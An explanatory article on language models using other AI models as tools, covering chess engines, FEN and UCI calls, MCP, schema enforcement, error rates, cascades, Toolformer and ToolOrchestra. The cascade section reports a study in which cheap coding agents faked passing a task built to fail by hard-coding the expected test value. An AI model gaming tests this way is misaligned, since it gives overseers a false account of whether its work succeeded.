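# Language models that use other AI models as tools, and how API access limits what can be combined

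## What it means for one AI model to use another as a tool

In 2026, AI models routinely use other AI models as tools. A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can send a chess position to a chess engine or a design problem to a stronger language model, then continue writing with the reply as part of its input. The model that sends the request is the caller, and the one that replies is the called model. A called model that is strong in one narrow domain, such as a chess engine, is a specialist. The newsletter essay *Tool Augmented LLMs* uses "tool" broadly to include search engines, code, robots, other neural networks and even the model itself.

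Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sells a ready-made system in which one model uses another as a tool. Its developer documentation, *Advisor tool*, describes a cheap, fast model that can pause partway through a task to get advice from a more capable one. The cheaper model determines when to call the advisor, "like any other tool". According to *The advisor strategy*, Anthropic's announcement of the feature, the same agent can search the web, run code and get advice in one working loop. People still disagree about how much can pass between the two models and how safe the combination is.

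Some specialist models are dangerous, so letting language models use them raises safety concerns. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could operate AI models for protein design, which can be used in medicine or to cause harm. Seven of the 15 language models refused every task, presumably because their developers had blocked this sort of request. The best of the other eight ran the specialist models well but planned the work unevenly. A language model that can do this lets people use specialist models they could not have run themselves.

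Chess is an easier example. A strong engine can score any move, so we can measure anything lost between the engine's answer and the caller's final words.

### What goes in and what comes out

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of one. Its context is its current input, such as instructions, the conversation so far and any attached documents. From the context, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability is on "Paris", and the rest is spread over tens of thousands of other tokens. Software then draws one token, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. The model computes p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) at each step *t*, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of these terms.

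A language model cannot move a chess piece or start an engine on its own. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explains that a language model by itself can only emit text, and some other process has to carry out any instructions in that text. That process is the harness, the ordinary software around the model. The model requests the use of an engine by writing a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a function and its arguments. The harness then runs the function and puts the result into the model's context.

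Most people who build on a language model don't have a copy of it. They use it through an API (application programming interface). Their program sends text to the provider, which runs the model on its own computers and returns text for a fee. Makers of open-weight models instead publish the parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model and examine its internals.

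A chess engine takes in a position, usually in Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), which fits the whole board on one line. Here is a position from a common opening:

`r1bqkb1r/pppp1ppp/2n2n2/4p3/2B1P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R w KQkq - 4 4`

Lowercase letters stand for Black's pieces, uppercase letters for White's, and digits for runs of empty squares. The "w" means White moves next, and the rest covers castling rights and move counts. The engine takes this description and returns a move, an evaluation, and the principal variation, which is the line of play it expects if both sides play their best. The evaluation is in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +150 for White means an advantage of about a pawn and a half.

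Chess engines search by trying moves, then replies, then replies to those, and scoring the positions they reach. Each position examined is a node, and searching more nodes generally improves play. The engine doesn't have to process English, and a language model can call it without knowing how search works, because the model only has to write the position as a FEN line, which is plain text. Glama's directory entry *Stockfish MCP Server* describes software that connects the open-source engine Stockfish to Claude and similar programs. Each call includes a complete FEN string, and the server keeps no record of the game.

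### How well language models play on their own

Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings, and in an Elo rating only differences carry information. If player A has rating *R*ᴬ and player B has rating *R*ᴮ, then A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᴮ − *R*ᴬ)/400)).

Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 about 0.91.

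*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rates language models and chess engines on a single scale, anchored to the ratings on Lichess, a free chess site. Each language model played 32 games, four against each of eight engines, with a high reasoning budget for each move.

| Player | Estimated rating |
| --- | --- |
| Stockfish, 10 nodes | 1978 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 2071 |
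| Stockfish, 100 nodes | 2085 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 2201 |
| Stockfish, 1,000 nodes | 2597 |
| Median Grandmaster on Lichess | 2730 |
| Stockfish, 3,000 nodes | 2838 |

GPT-5.6 Sol plays about as well as Stockfish does when limited to searching 100 positions, or nodes. At 3,000 nodes, which an ordinary laptop can search in well under a tenth of a second, the formula gives Stockfish an expected score of about 99 percent against Sol and 97.5 percent against Gemini. That is still a severe limit for Stockfish. Bhaskar and colleagues had it search a million nodes to determine which moves were right or wrong in their test positions.

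By a rough calculation, thirty-two games leave a margin of error of more than a hundred points on each language model's rating. Sol and Gemini could therefore be in the wrong order, but the gap between either of them and a full engine is too large for this error to explain. Later models may play better.

The quality of individual moves is consistent with these results. Bhaskar and colleagues call a move a mistake if it lowers the player's expected win rate by ten percent or more compared with the engine's best move. On 1,000 positions from human games, Sol's first choice was a mistake about 13 percent of the time and Gemini's 11 percent. These rates are respectable for models that weren't built for chess, but a player who makes such a mistake every eight or nine moves will lose to any decent engine. A single game with Sol also often cost the researchers more than $15.

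Adding the same constant to every Elo rating in a pool does not change the predicted results, so the zero point has to be chosen. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had language models play each other at chess, 40 games to a pair, and set zero at the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2. Its rating of 1325 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview therefore means 1325 points above DeepSeek V3.2, and does not contradict the rating of 2201 for a model of the same family. It cannot be compared with 1325 on Lichess or with a rating from the international chess federation.

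Game Arena does show that some models often give illegal or garbled moves, a weakness that a rating doesn't show. The models got the position and the move history, but no list of legal moves and no tools. They could retry up to three times after an illegal or garbled move. The best models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five, mostly late in the game, when memorized openings no longer help. An engine doesn't have this problem because it generates its moves from the rules.

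A chess engine can find a good move without a language model, but it cannot explain its analysis in words. A learner who wants to know why a sacrifice failed gets a score, such as "−180", and a string of moves. A language model can take the question in ordinary words, work out which position it concerns, have the engine analyze it, and put the result into sentences.

### Calling, training and merging

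When one model calls another, neither model's parameters change. A developer could instead train the caller on examples of the specialist's skill, changing its parameters so that it can do the task without a call. This approach has worked poorly so far for teaching chess to general-purpose language models. C1-4B, a small language model with special chess training, lost all 32 of its games in tests by Bhaskar and colleagues. Networks trained on chess from the start play much better, but they cannot hold a conversation.

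*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), from the company AI21 Labs, made the fullest early argument for calling other models and tools. It proposed a router, a small neural network that sends each input to the "expert" module that suits it, such as a language model, a calculator or a database. The paper noted that tuning a language model for one task makes it less versatile, and that a model trained on a new task tends to forget old ones unless it is retrained on all of them. Adding a module doesn't change the existing ones, and only the router has to be retrained.

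AI21 tested its system on arithmetic. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, added two-digit numbers perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 80 percent with three digits, 26 percent with four and 9 percent with five. The AI21 system passed its sums to a calculator. After training only on single-digit sums, it added numbers of up to nine digits without error. Language models have since become far better at arithmetic, but the argument for using a separate tool still holds wherever a specialist system is far ahead, as in chess.

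Even a tool that never makes mistakes is little use if the model calling it sends it the wrong request. In the system Karpas and colleagues trained, the calculator was always correct, so every error came from the request. When they trained the system on sums written in digits and tested it on sums written in words ("twenty seven plus thirteen"), accuracy dropped to 16 percent.

Merging goes further than calling or training. A developer joins two networks so that one reads the other's internal states, the vectors of numbers it computes between its input and its output. Bhaskar and colleagues merged a chess network with a small language model, and the hybrid, QUEEN, reached a rating of 2697. Merging requires access to the inside of both networks, which most people who use a commercial language model do not have.

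### Levels of access

How a developer can combine two models depends on how much access they have to each one. The levels below go from least to most access. For each level, the example shows what the developer would get if the called model were a language model asked about a chess position.

| Level of access | What the developer gets |
| --- | --- |
| Finished text | A written answer, such as "Move the bishop to g5, because…" |
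| Structured calls | The same answer in fixed fields that software can read: move, evaluation, expected line |
| Token probabilities | How likely the model found each possible next token, say 60 percent for one move and 30 for another |
| Internal states | The vectors from which those probabilities came |
| Weights | All the parameters, to run, copy, retrain or join to another network |

Structured calls differ from finished text mainly in format. Software can read them more reliably, but they reveal nothing more about how the model arrived at its answer. Token probabilities are the first type of output that does. APIs that provide them report their logarithms, called logprobs, so a probability of 0.5 appears as about −0.69. Someone who has the model's weights can compute everything listed above them in the table.

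Anthropic's advisor is at the top of the table, even though one company runs both models. The advisor reads the calling model's entire transcript and typically generates 1,400 to 1,800 tokens, of which 400 to 700 are advice. The rest is private reasoning, which Anthropic removes before returning the advice to the caller. With some advisor models, Anthropic also encrypts the advice so that the caller can read it but the developer who pays for it can't.

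"Fine-grained" access to a model can mean more information per call or narrower permission per call. A chess engine that returns its five best moves with an evaluation of each gives finer-grained information than one that returns a single move, and token probabilities are finer-grained than text. Narrower permission means the developer limits what the caller may do. The web browser that OpenAI built for ChatGPT in 2023 could fetch pages but not submit forms, which ruled out purchases and other transactions. A developer can also cap the number of times a model may consult Anthropic's advisor within one request. A chess site could combine both kinds of fine-grained access by giving a language model the engine's complete analysis, but only for finished games.

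### From forum questions to a standard

After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, people on AI forums asked whether language models could learn to query existing tools, such as a calculator, instead of learning addition from scratch. One person asked about connecting GPT-3 to a chess engine so that it could explain the engine's moves. Another replied that this would be more like two separate agents with an agreed way of interacting than a single mind. The MRKL proposal followed in May 2022. In 2023, the research systems Toolformer and HuggingGPT had language models call tools themselves, and HuggingGPT's tools were other AI models. In March of that year, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to plugins from a dozen outside companies, including the computation firm Wolfram. OpenAI expected open standards for such connections to emerge, and Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (MCP) presented one in November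 2024. Until then, each new data source had needed its own custom connector. With MCP, a developer wraps a tool or data source in a server once, and any AI application that supports the standard can use it.

Use of MCP has grown quickly since then. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, count more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's software kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from about 90 million in November 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees the protocol, reports in *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) that ChatGPT users triggered 98 times as many MCP calls in August 2026 as in January. Neither figure separates the use of AI models from the use of calendars, email and databases, which probably account for most of the traffic. A request to Stockfish takes the same form as a request for calendar appointments.

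## How a single call works, from request to answer

Suppose a chess learner gives a language model this position and asks what White should play:

`r1bqkb1r/pppp1ppp/2n2n2/4p2Q/2B1P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNB1K1NR w KQkq - 4 4`

White's queen on h5 and bishop on c4 both attack the pawn on f7, next to Black's king. The queen can take that pawn and give checkmate. Many language models would find this move without an engine, but the position is a convenient example because it has only one right answer.

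### The steps of a call

The developer first writes a schema for the engine tool, a machine-readable description of its name, purpose and arguments. This one is in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and follows the layout in OpenAI's *Function calling* guide:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "analyze_position",
  "description": "Find the best move in a chess position with Stockfish.",
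  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "fen": {"type": "string", "description": "The position in FEN"},
      "depth": {"type": "integer", "description": "Search depth in half-moves"}
    },
    "required": ["fen", "depth"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The provider's software puts this description into the model's context ahead of the learner's question, and the developer pays for its tokens like any other input. Each model has its own layout for the description. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a blog tutorial, shows the raw text that two open-weight models receive. Mistral Small gets the JSON almost unchanged between a pair of markers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gets something closer to function declarations in a programming language, with the descriptions as comments.

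The model then generates tokens as usual. If it calls the tool, it writes something like this:

```json
{"name": "analyze_position",
 "arguments": {
   "fen": "r1bqkb1r/pppp1ppp/2n2n2/4p2Q/2B1P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNB1K1NR w KQkq - 4 4",
   "depth": 12}}
```

Generation stops there, before the engine has received anything. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that Claude's API labels such a response with the stop reason `tool_use`, so the harness can tell it from a finished answer.

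The harness checks that the function exists and that the arguments fit the schema. It then sends Stockfish commands in the Universal Chess Interface (UCI), a text protocol that most chess programs share:

```
uci
isready
position fen r1bqkb1r/pppp1ppp/2n2n2/4p2Q/2B1P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNB1K1NR w KQkq - 4 4
go depth 12
```

The first two commands put the engine in UCI mode and check that it is ready, and it replies `uciok` and `readyok`. The third sets up the board, and the fourth starts the search. In the output format that Stockfish's *UCI & Commands* documents, the important parts of the answer are:

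```
info depth 1 ... score mate 1 ... pv h5f7
bestmove h5f7
```

A score of `mate 1` means that the side to move can checkmate on this move, and `pv` is the principal variation. A UCI move consists of its starting square followed by its destination, so `h5f7` moves the queen from h5 to f7.

The harness might shorten this to `{"best_move": "h5f7", "mate_in": 1}`. It adds the result to the context, with an ID that ties it to the request, and runs the model again. The model can now write, "Take the pawn on f7 with your queen. It's checkmate, and the king can't take the queen because your bishop protects it." The engine supplied the move and the fact that it was checkmate, and the language model added the explanation about the bishop.

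A language model keeps no memory between requests, so each new request from the harness has to include the question, the tool descriptions, the call and the result. If the model's next response contains another call, the harness repeats the process. This cycle is called the agent loop. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) traces the pattern to ReAct, a research system that alternated reasoning, actions and observations. The loop takes little code. Educated Guesswork's complete agent, for example, has fewer than 350 lines.

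The model gets a tool's result only through what the harness puts in its context. In Educated Guesswork's example agent, the tool for reading a room's temperature had no thermometer and always returned 25, so the model reported 25°C. In one run the model also filled in "living room" when the user hadn't named a room. The wording of a result can also affect the model's answer. When a tool for turning on the heat returned an empty string, Mistral's model replied that it had no access to external tools.

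### The right answer for the wrong board

To call the engine, the model had to copy the learner's FEN into an argument. Suppose it writes `4p1Q1` for the fifth rank instead of `4p2Q`, which puts the queen on g5 instead of h5. Both strings describe eight squares, so the mistake passes the schema and even a check that the FEN is well formed. That check would reject `4p1Q`, which describes only seven squares.

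White has no checkmate if the queen is on g5. Stockfish might return a quiet move such as `d2d3`, which is sensible for the board it received. On the learner's real board, `d2d3` misses checkmate and lets Black's knight take the queen for nothing. The move is legal on both boards, so checking its legality wouldn't reveal the problem.

Stockfish isn't designed to catch bad input either. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the engine assumes the FEN is correct and may crash if it isn't. UCI has no established way for an engine to report a bad position, so the calling program has to check the FEN itself.

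Many chess tools allow this error. The Stockfish server in Glama's directory requires a complete FEN with every call, as do the position and engine tools that *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) gave a language model for checking chess commentary. Copying a FEN already in the context should be fairly easy for a strong model, but building one from a list of moves is harder. In *ChessArena* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 reconstructed the board correctly only 5 percent of the time in blindfold play, and another reasoning model did so 1 percent of the time. Those models are old now, but *Zugwise* (2026), a system for digitizing handwritten scoresheets, still uses ordinary chess software to track the board because language models remain unreliable at doing so through a complete game.

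A safer harness keeps the board itself. It gives the model one tool for entering a move and another, with no arguments, for analyzing the current position. For the learner's game, the harness would send Stockfish this:

`position startpos moves e2e4 e7e5 f1c4 b8c6 d1h5 g8f6`

Stockfish's documentation recommends sending the game's moves because the engine needs the history to detect draws by repetition. The model can't misplace the queen in an analysis request, since the request doesn't include the queen's position. If the model tries to enter `g5f7` when g5 is empty, the harness returns an error. OpenAI similarly advises developers to have the application supply values it already knows, such as an order number, instead of having the model fill them in.

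Some mistakes still get through. The model could enter a legal move that the learner never played, and the harness would accept it. If the learner starts from a FEN instead of a game, ordinary code can copy it. If the learner describes the position in words, the harness can at least display the board for the learner to confirm.

### Stop, insert, resume

To call a tool while it is generating text, a language model needs an interface that can stop its output, insert the tool's result and resume generation. If the model keeps writing after its request, it may make up the tool's answer.

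A plain text API with stop sequences was already enough to let a model call a chess engine. A stop sequence is a string that ends generation when the model writes it. A developer could tell the model to write `ENGINE[position]` whenever it needs analysis, give a few examples, and set the closing bracket as the stop sequence. Generation stops once the model has written the position in FEN notation. The harness runs the engine, adds `] = h5f7, mate in 1` to the text, and sends everything back for the model to continue. The provider doesn't need to know that a chess engine is involved.

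Even the stop sequence is convenient but not necessary. The harness could let the model keep generating text, delete everything after the request, and insert the real result there. This wastes tokens but gives the model the same context to continue from.

A person can do the harness's job in a chat window. The learner copies the FEN from the model's reply into a chess program, runs the engine, and pastes the answer back into the chat. This is slow, and people make copying errors, but it needs no API, so calls that exchange only text require very little access to either model.

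### What native tool calling added

Providers have since built tool calling into their models and APIs, partly by training models on the format. Anthropic, for example, publishes schemas for common tools, such as those for editing files and running shell commands, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful uses of them. According to Anthropic, Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. A developer's chess tool lacks this advantage, but a model trained in general tool use can still call it from its description.

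Another improvement is output that has to fit the schema. In OpenAI's API, this is strict mode. The usual technique is to work out, at each step, the set *A* of tokens that could still lead to valid output. Software then sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

p′(x) = p(x) / Σ p(y), for x in *A*, where the sum runs over every token y in *A*.

After `"depth":`, for example, the model can write a number but not "quite deep". The constraint guarantees only the form of a call, so a schema that requires a string will accept the FEN with the misplaced queen.

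A tighter schema can rule out more mistakes. A harness that keeps track of the board could list the legal moves as the only permitted values for the next move, and the schema can then enforce that list. Showing the model the list without enforcing it also helps. In *ChessArena*, GPT-4.1 chose a legal move about 98 percent of the time with the list and 68 percent without it. But *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that models sometimes chose moves that weren't on a list they had just received.

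Models can also write several calls at once. A model might send the engine five candidate moves in parallel instead of waiting for each result. When there are many calls, writing a short program to make them can be easier. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* lets a model write JavaScript with loops and conditions, and intermediate results can stay in the program instead of filling the model's context. Such a program could use the engine to score thirty moves and return only the best three.

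In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 309 tasks, comparing tool calls written in JSON with calls written as Python code. Python did at least as well as JSON for 11 of the models. With Python, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 72 to 83 percent, while GPT-4o's fell from 82 to 55 percent. GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models often wrote the characters `\n` where their programs needed actual line breaks, so the programs crashed.

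The biggest difference came with very large batches. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote complete sets of up to 70 parallel JSON calls, but it completed only three-quarters of the sets of 72 and none of the sets of 100. It could handle 100 calls when it wrote them as code. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 in JSON as well, so JSON itself isn't the obstacle. The functions in these tests only returned their arguments, so Patel and colleagues measured whether models wrote the right calls, not whether they used the answers well.

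### Registries and connection protocols

A company with many tools can keep them in a typed registry, a catalog that software uses to check each call. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Airbnb, whose customer-support assistant handles millions of conversations a month. Each entry lists a tool's schema, the conditions for using it, what to log and where to apply safety checks. The orchestrator can take at most three steps per turn. If it writes an invalid call, the system falls back to a cautious reply based on the information it already has.

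Airbnb's older system sometimes offered customers actions that didn't exist, such as an invented refund option, in 2.14 percent of turns. In the new system, the orchestrator must choose an action by its ID, and software checks that ID against the allowed list. On the same replayed conversations, no invented actions reached customers. Choosing reservations through a separate tool also raised precision, the share of selected reservations that were correct, from 8 to 89 percent, but recall, the share of relevant reservations that the system found, fell from 75 to 67 percent.

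The harness can use MCP to connect to tools that other people have made. An MCP server provides a list of its tools, with names, descriptions and schemas similar to the chess engine's. The harness passes the list to the model, forwards any calls to the server, and returns the results. Educated Guesswork points out that the model doesn't need any information about MCP. If a different protocol replaced it, developers would have to change the harness but not the model.

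The July 2026 version of MCP made the protocol stateless, so a server no longer has to keep connection state from one request to the next. Flavio's *Stateless MCP* explains that each request now carries everything the server needs, and applications track ongoing work with explicit IDs. A chess server could still keep the board by issuing a game ID, which the harness would send with every move. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 950 MCP servers in Claude's directory.

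The same version started to phase out Sampling, a feature that let a tool's server request text from the caller's language model. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* reports a twelve-month window for its removal.

Agent-to-agent protocols let systems that may each have their own models and tools work together on longer jobs. The best known is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation that June. An agent publishes a card that describes its skills and how to reach it. Another agent can then give it a task, follow its progress, answer its questions and collect the finished work. Neither agent has to reveal its internal workings. A developer can also wrap a whole agent as a single MCP tool, which the caller will use as it would use Stockfish.

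### How often calls go wrong

Small models often get the format wrong. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) tested models with fewer than two billion parameters and recorded 658 failures. In 588 of them, the software couldn't recover usable JSON from the output.

When stronger models fail, they usually write valid calls with the wrong content. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran three models ten times each on 150 tasks. Malformed output accounted for 30 percent of failures by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 7 percent by one with 70 billion, and under 1 percent by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini still failed about a fifth of the time, almost always because of wrong arguments or the wrong number of calls, which are harder for a harness to catch than malformed output.

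A call that runs without an error can still be wrong. In *EmailBench* (2026), a test of office tasks, the listed models made between 92 and 99.7 percent of their calls without an observed failure, but those calls could still use the wrong filter or perform an unintended operation. Error messages don't always help a model correct its mistake, either. One GPT-5.5 configuration made 98 follow-up calls after failures, and only 14 percent succeeded.

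*Taxi* (2026) looked for mistakes made by agents that search code for security flaws. Depending on the model, the agents used wrong tool arguments 7 to 19 times per 1,000 steps. Some also treated a failed or empty search as evidence, up to about 6 times per 1,000 steps. Harnesses can make failures more obvious. For example, Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes an `is_error` field that marks a result as an error.

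*PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 3,000 requests in Chinese. Of these, 2,500 required a tool call, and the other 500 were designed to lead the models to make calls they shouldn't.

| Model | Correct when a call was needed | Missed a needed call | Wrong arguments | Made a call it shouldn't have |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 14% | 18% | 29% |
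| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 18% | 17% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 18% | 19% | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55% | 24% | 21% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 34% | 17% | 33% |

The first three percentages in each row are shares of the 2,500 requests that needed a call, and the last is a share of the requests that didn't. Dates and times caused the most argument errors for every model.

These error rates are probably much higher than in everyday use, because Xu and colleagues chose many of the requests for their difficulty. On easy requests that needed a call, the models got 75 to 94 percent right, compared with 3 to 11 percent on the hardest. Newer models may also do better. Correct arguments alone don't make a model good at using tools. GPT-5.4 had the fewest argument errors of the five models but came last because it so often failed to call a tool when it needed one.

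## How a model decides when to call and which model to choose

A model can fail to call another model when it needs help, as GPT-5.4 often did, or call one when it doesn't. Developers have tried using prompt instructions, training on text, and reinforcement learning to teach models when to call. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores.

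### When a call is worth its price

A call is worth making if the expected gain in correctness outweighs the money and the delay. Let p₀ be the chance that the caller gets the answer right alone, p₁ the chance that it does so with help, and V the value of a right answer. If the call costs c in money and d in delay, both in the same units as V, the caller should make it when

(p₁ − p₀) × V > c + d.

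Suppose a chess site values a correct answer at 10 cents, and its language model finds a sound move 87 percent of the time alone and 99 percent of the time with an engine. The engine adds 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 cents of expected value, so calling it is worthwhile if the extra tokens and the wait cost 0.3 cents. Calling a stronger language model that costs 4 cents and finds a sound move 93 percent of the time is not worthwhile, because it adds only 0.6 cents of expected value.

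These are averages over many positions. In a position with an obvious checkmate, the model might be right 98 percent of the time without help, so the engine adds only 0.1 cents of value and the model should answer on its own. The hard part of deciding whether to call is therefore estimating how likely the model is to be wrong on the question at hand.

A developer can also take the decision away from the caller. A router like AI21's picks a model before any of them has tried to answer. A cascade starts with a cheap model, checks its answer, and goes on to an expensive model only if the answer fails. If the two models cost c₁ and c₂, and a share *a* of the cheap answers pass, the average cost is

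c₁ + (1 − a) × c₂.

If the cheap model costs 1 cent per question and the expensive one costs 10, a cascade costs 5 cents per question on average when 60 percent of the cheap model's answers pass the check. When only 5 percent pass, it costs 10.5 cents, more than going straight to the expensive model. Course slides from UT Austin call a cheap answer that fails the check "paid rework" and recommend dividing all spending, including human review, by the number of results that pass.

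A cascade also needs a reliable way to check answers. *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) describes a coding task that was built to fail, so that an honest agent would report a failing test. In 10 of 13 configurations of a cheap model family, the agent "passed" by writing the expected value into the code. A cascade that let such a model grade its own work would accept the answer and never call the expensive model.

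### Choosing from instructions and descriptions

The simplest method is to tell the caller which models are available and when to use them. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *HuggingGPT*, did this with ChatGPT and the models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Their system worked in four stages:

1. ChatGPT broke the user's request into tasks and noted which tasks needed the output of an earlier one.
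2. It chose a model for each task from a list of written descriptions.
3. The harness ran the chosen models, in parallel where no task had to wait for another.
4. ChatGPT wrote an answer from the results.

One sample plan in the prompt produces a picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose as a person in an existing image. One model extracts the pose, and a second draws the new picture from the pose and the text.

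Hugging Face had far too many models to describe in one prompt. The software kept only those for the right type of task, ranked them by downloads, and showed ChatGPT the top few. ChatGPT returned the ID of one model and a reason for choosing it. A developer could add a model by supplying a description, without training anything. The weak point was the quality of the information, because download counts favor old and popular models, and a description on a sharing site may omit the model's weaknesses. The instructions were also to choose the most appropriate model, so price played no part.

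Developers still steer calls with prompts, and Anthropic has measured how much the wording matters for its advisor tool. The caller decides only when to call the advisor and doesn't write a question. Without extra instructions, callers tended to call the advisor too rarely on coding tasks. A short reminder after the first turn raised the pass rate of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, by about 7 percentage points. The same reminder had no measurable effect on the mid-sized Sonnet models and slightly lowered the pass rate of the larger Opus models.

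Anthropic also tried a prompt that required the caller to consult the advisor before its first change to a file. This raised Haiku's score by about 7.5 points on coding but lowered it by about 4 points on a web-browsing test. With Opus, the rule raised scores by 7 to 10 points on tasks where the model had been calling the advisor too rarely, but it also caused needless calls elsewhere, and the overall effect was roughly zero. A rule like this raises the calling rate on every task, including those the caller would have solved alone.

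### Learning from text where a call helps

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a language model work out from ordinary text where a call would be useful. They prompted the model to insert possible calls into a large body of text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the next words easier to predict. Then they trained the model on the text with those calls included. The model's tools included a calculator, a search engine, and two other AI models, one for answering questions and one for translation.

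Consider a call inserted at position *i* in a text x₁, …, xₙ. If *z* is the inserted material, the model's prediction loss on the text that follows is

L(z) = −Σ wⱼ₋ᵢ log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), summed over j from i to n.

The weights *w* fall to zero within a few tokens, so only the words just after the call count. Let L⁺ be the loss when *z* contains the call and its result. Let L⁻ be the loss without a call or the loss with the call but no result, whichever is smaller. Toolformer keeps the call if

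L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ,

where τ is a margin set in advance. The version with no result is there because the wording of a request can itself give a hint, and the tool should get no credit for that.

Suppose the text reads "White's best move is Qxf7#", and treat the move as one token. The model gives it a probability of 20 percent without a call, 25 percent after seeing only the request, and 90 percent after seeing the engine's answer. The losses are 1.61, 1.39 and 0.11. The answer therefore lowers the loss by 1.39 − 0.11 = 1.28, and the call is kept if the required margin is 1. If the model had already given the move 60 percent, its loss would have been 0.51, and even a perfect answer could not have lowered it by 1. A margin of 1 means that the result has to make the text about 2.7 times as probable. The calls that are kept are therefore in places where the model was unsure, which is where a call is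 worthwhile.

But the filter measures agreement with the text, which can be wrong. If a forum post recommends a bad move, the engine's correct answer makes the post harder to predict, and the filter drops the call. The inequality also has no term for price, so a call to a huge language model counts the same as a call to a calculator.

### Reinforcement learning with a price on each call

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to direct search tools, a code interpreter and other language models, some of them far stronger than itself. The training took price into account. They named the resulting model Orchestrator-8B.

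The orchestrator reads a description of each model it can call. To produce these descriptions, Su and colleagues gave each model ten sample tasks and had another language model summarize what the tested model did and whether it succeeded. According to its description, for example, Qwen3-32B is strong in biology, uneven in chemistry, and sometimes gets function parameters wrong. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the descriptions include weaknesses observed during testing.

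During training, the orchestrator makes several attempts at each task. For each attempt, the software records a list *M* that contains the number of calls to each tool, a 1 or 0 for a right or wrong answer, the cost in dollars with a minus sign, and the time taken with a minus sign. It rescales each entry across the attempts, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1:

M̂ₖ = (Mₖ − min Mₖ) / (max Mₖ − min Mₖ).

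A second list, *P*, holds a weight between 0 and 1 for each entry, according to what the user cares about. The reward is

R = Σ Pₖ M̂ₖ if the answer is right, and R = 0 if it is wrong.

Here are three invented attempts at one task, with weights of 1 for correctness, 0.5 for cost, 0.25 for time and 0 for the individual tools:

| Attempt | Answer | Cost | Time | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
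| A | Right | 12 cents | 70 seconds | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1.0 |
| B | Right | 4 cents | 30 seconds | 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| C | Wrong | 2 cents | 20 seconds | 0 |

Training then makes the choices in B more likely and those in C less likely, because B scored above the group's average and C below it. The cheapest attempt receives no reward because its answer was wrong.

The weights on individual tools express preferences such as privacy. In one example, a user with confidential files wants to avoid outside APIs, so local search and two open-weight models get a weight of 1 and everything else, including accuracy, cost and time, gets 0. A wrong answer still gets no reward, but among right answers, the reward is highest for attempts that call the favored tools most often, whether or not the calls were useful.

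Su and colleagues also varied the available tools and their prices between training tasks, so that the orchestrator had to read the options each time instead of learning to favor one tool.

### What the trained orchestrator achieved

The main test was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. The table gives each caller's score with basic tools only (search, code and similar functions) and its score when it could also call other language models. Costs are in US cents per question, averaged over this exam and FRAMES, a test of fact-finding across several Wikipedia articles.

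| Caller | Score, basic tools | Cost | Score, tools and models | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 4.7% | 1.3 | 30.6% | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.0% | 12.3 | 32.8% | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19.8% | 76.2 | 34.6% | 52.5 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 30.2 | 21.2% | 17.8 |
| Orchestrator-8B | not tested | | 37.1% | 9.2 |

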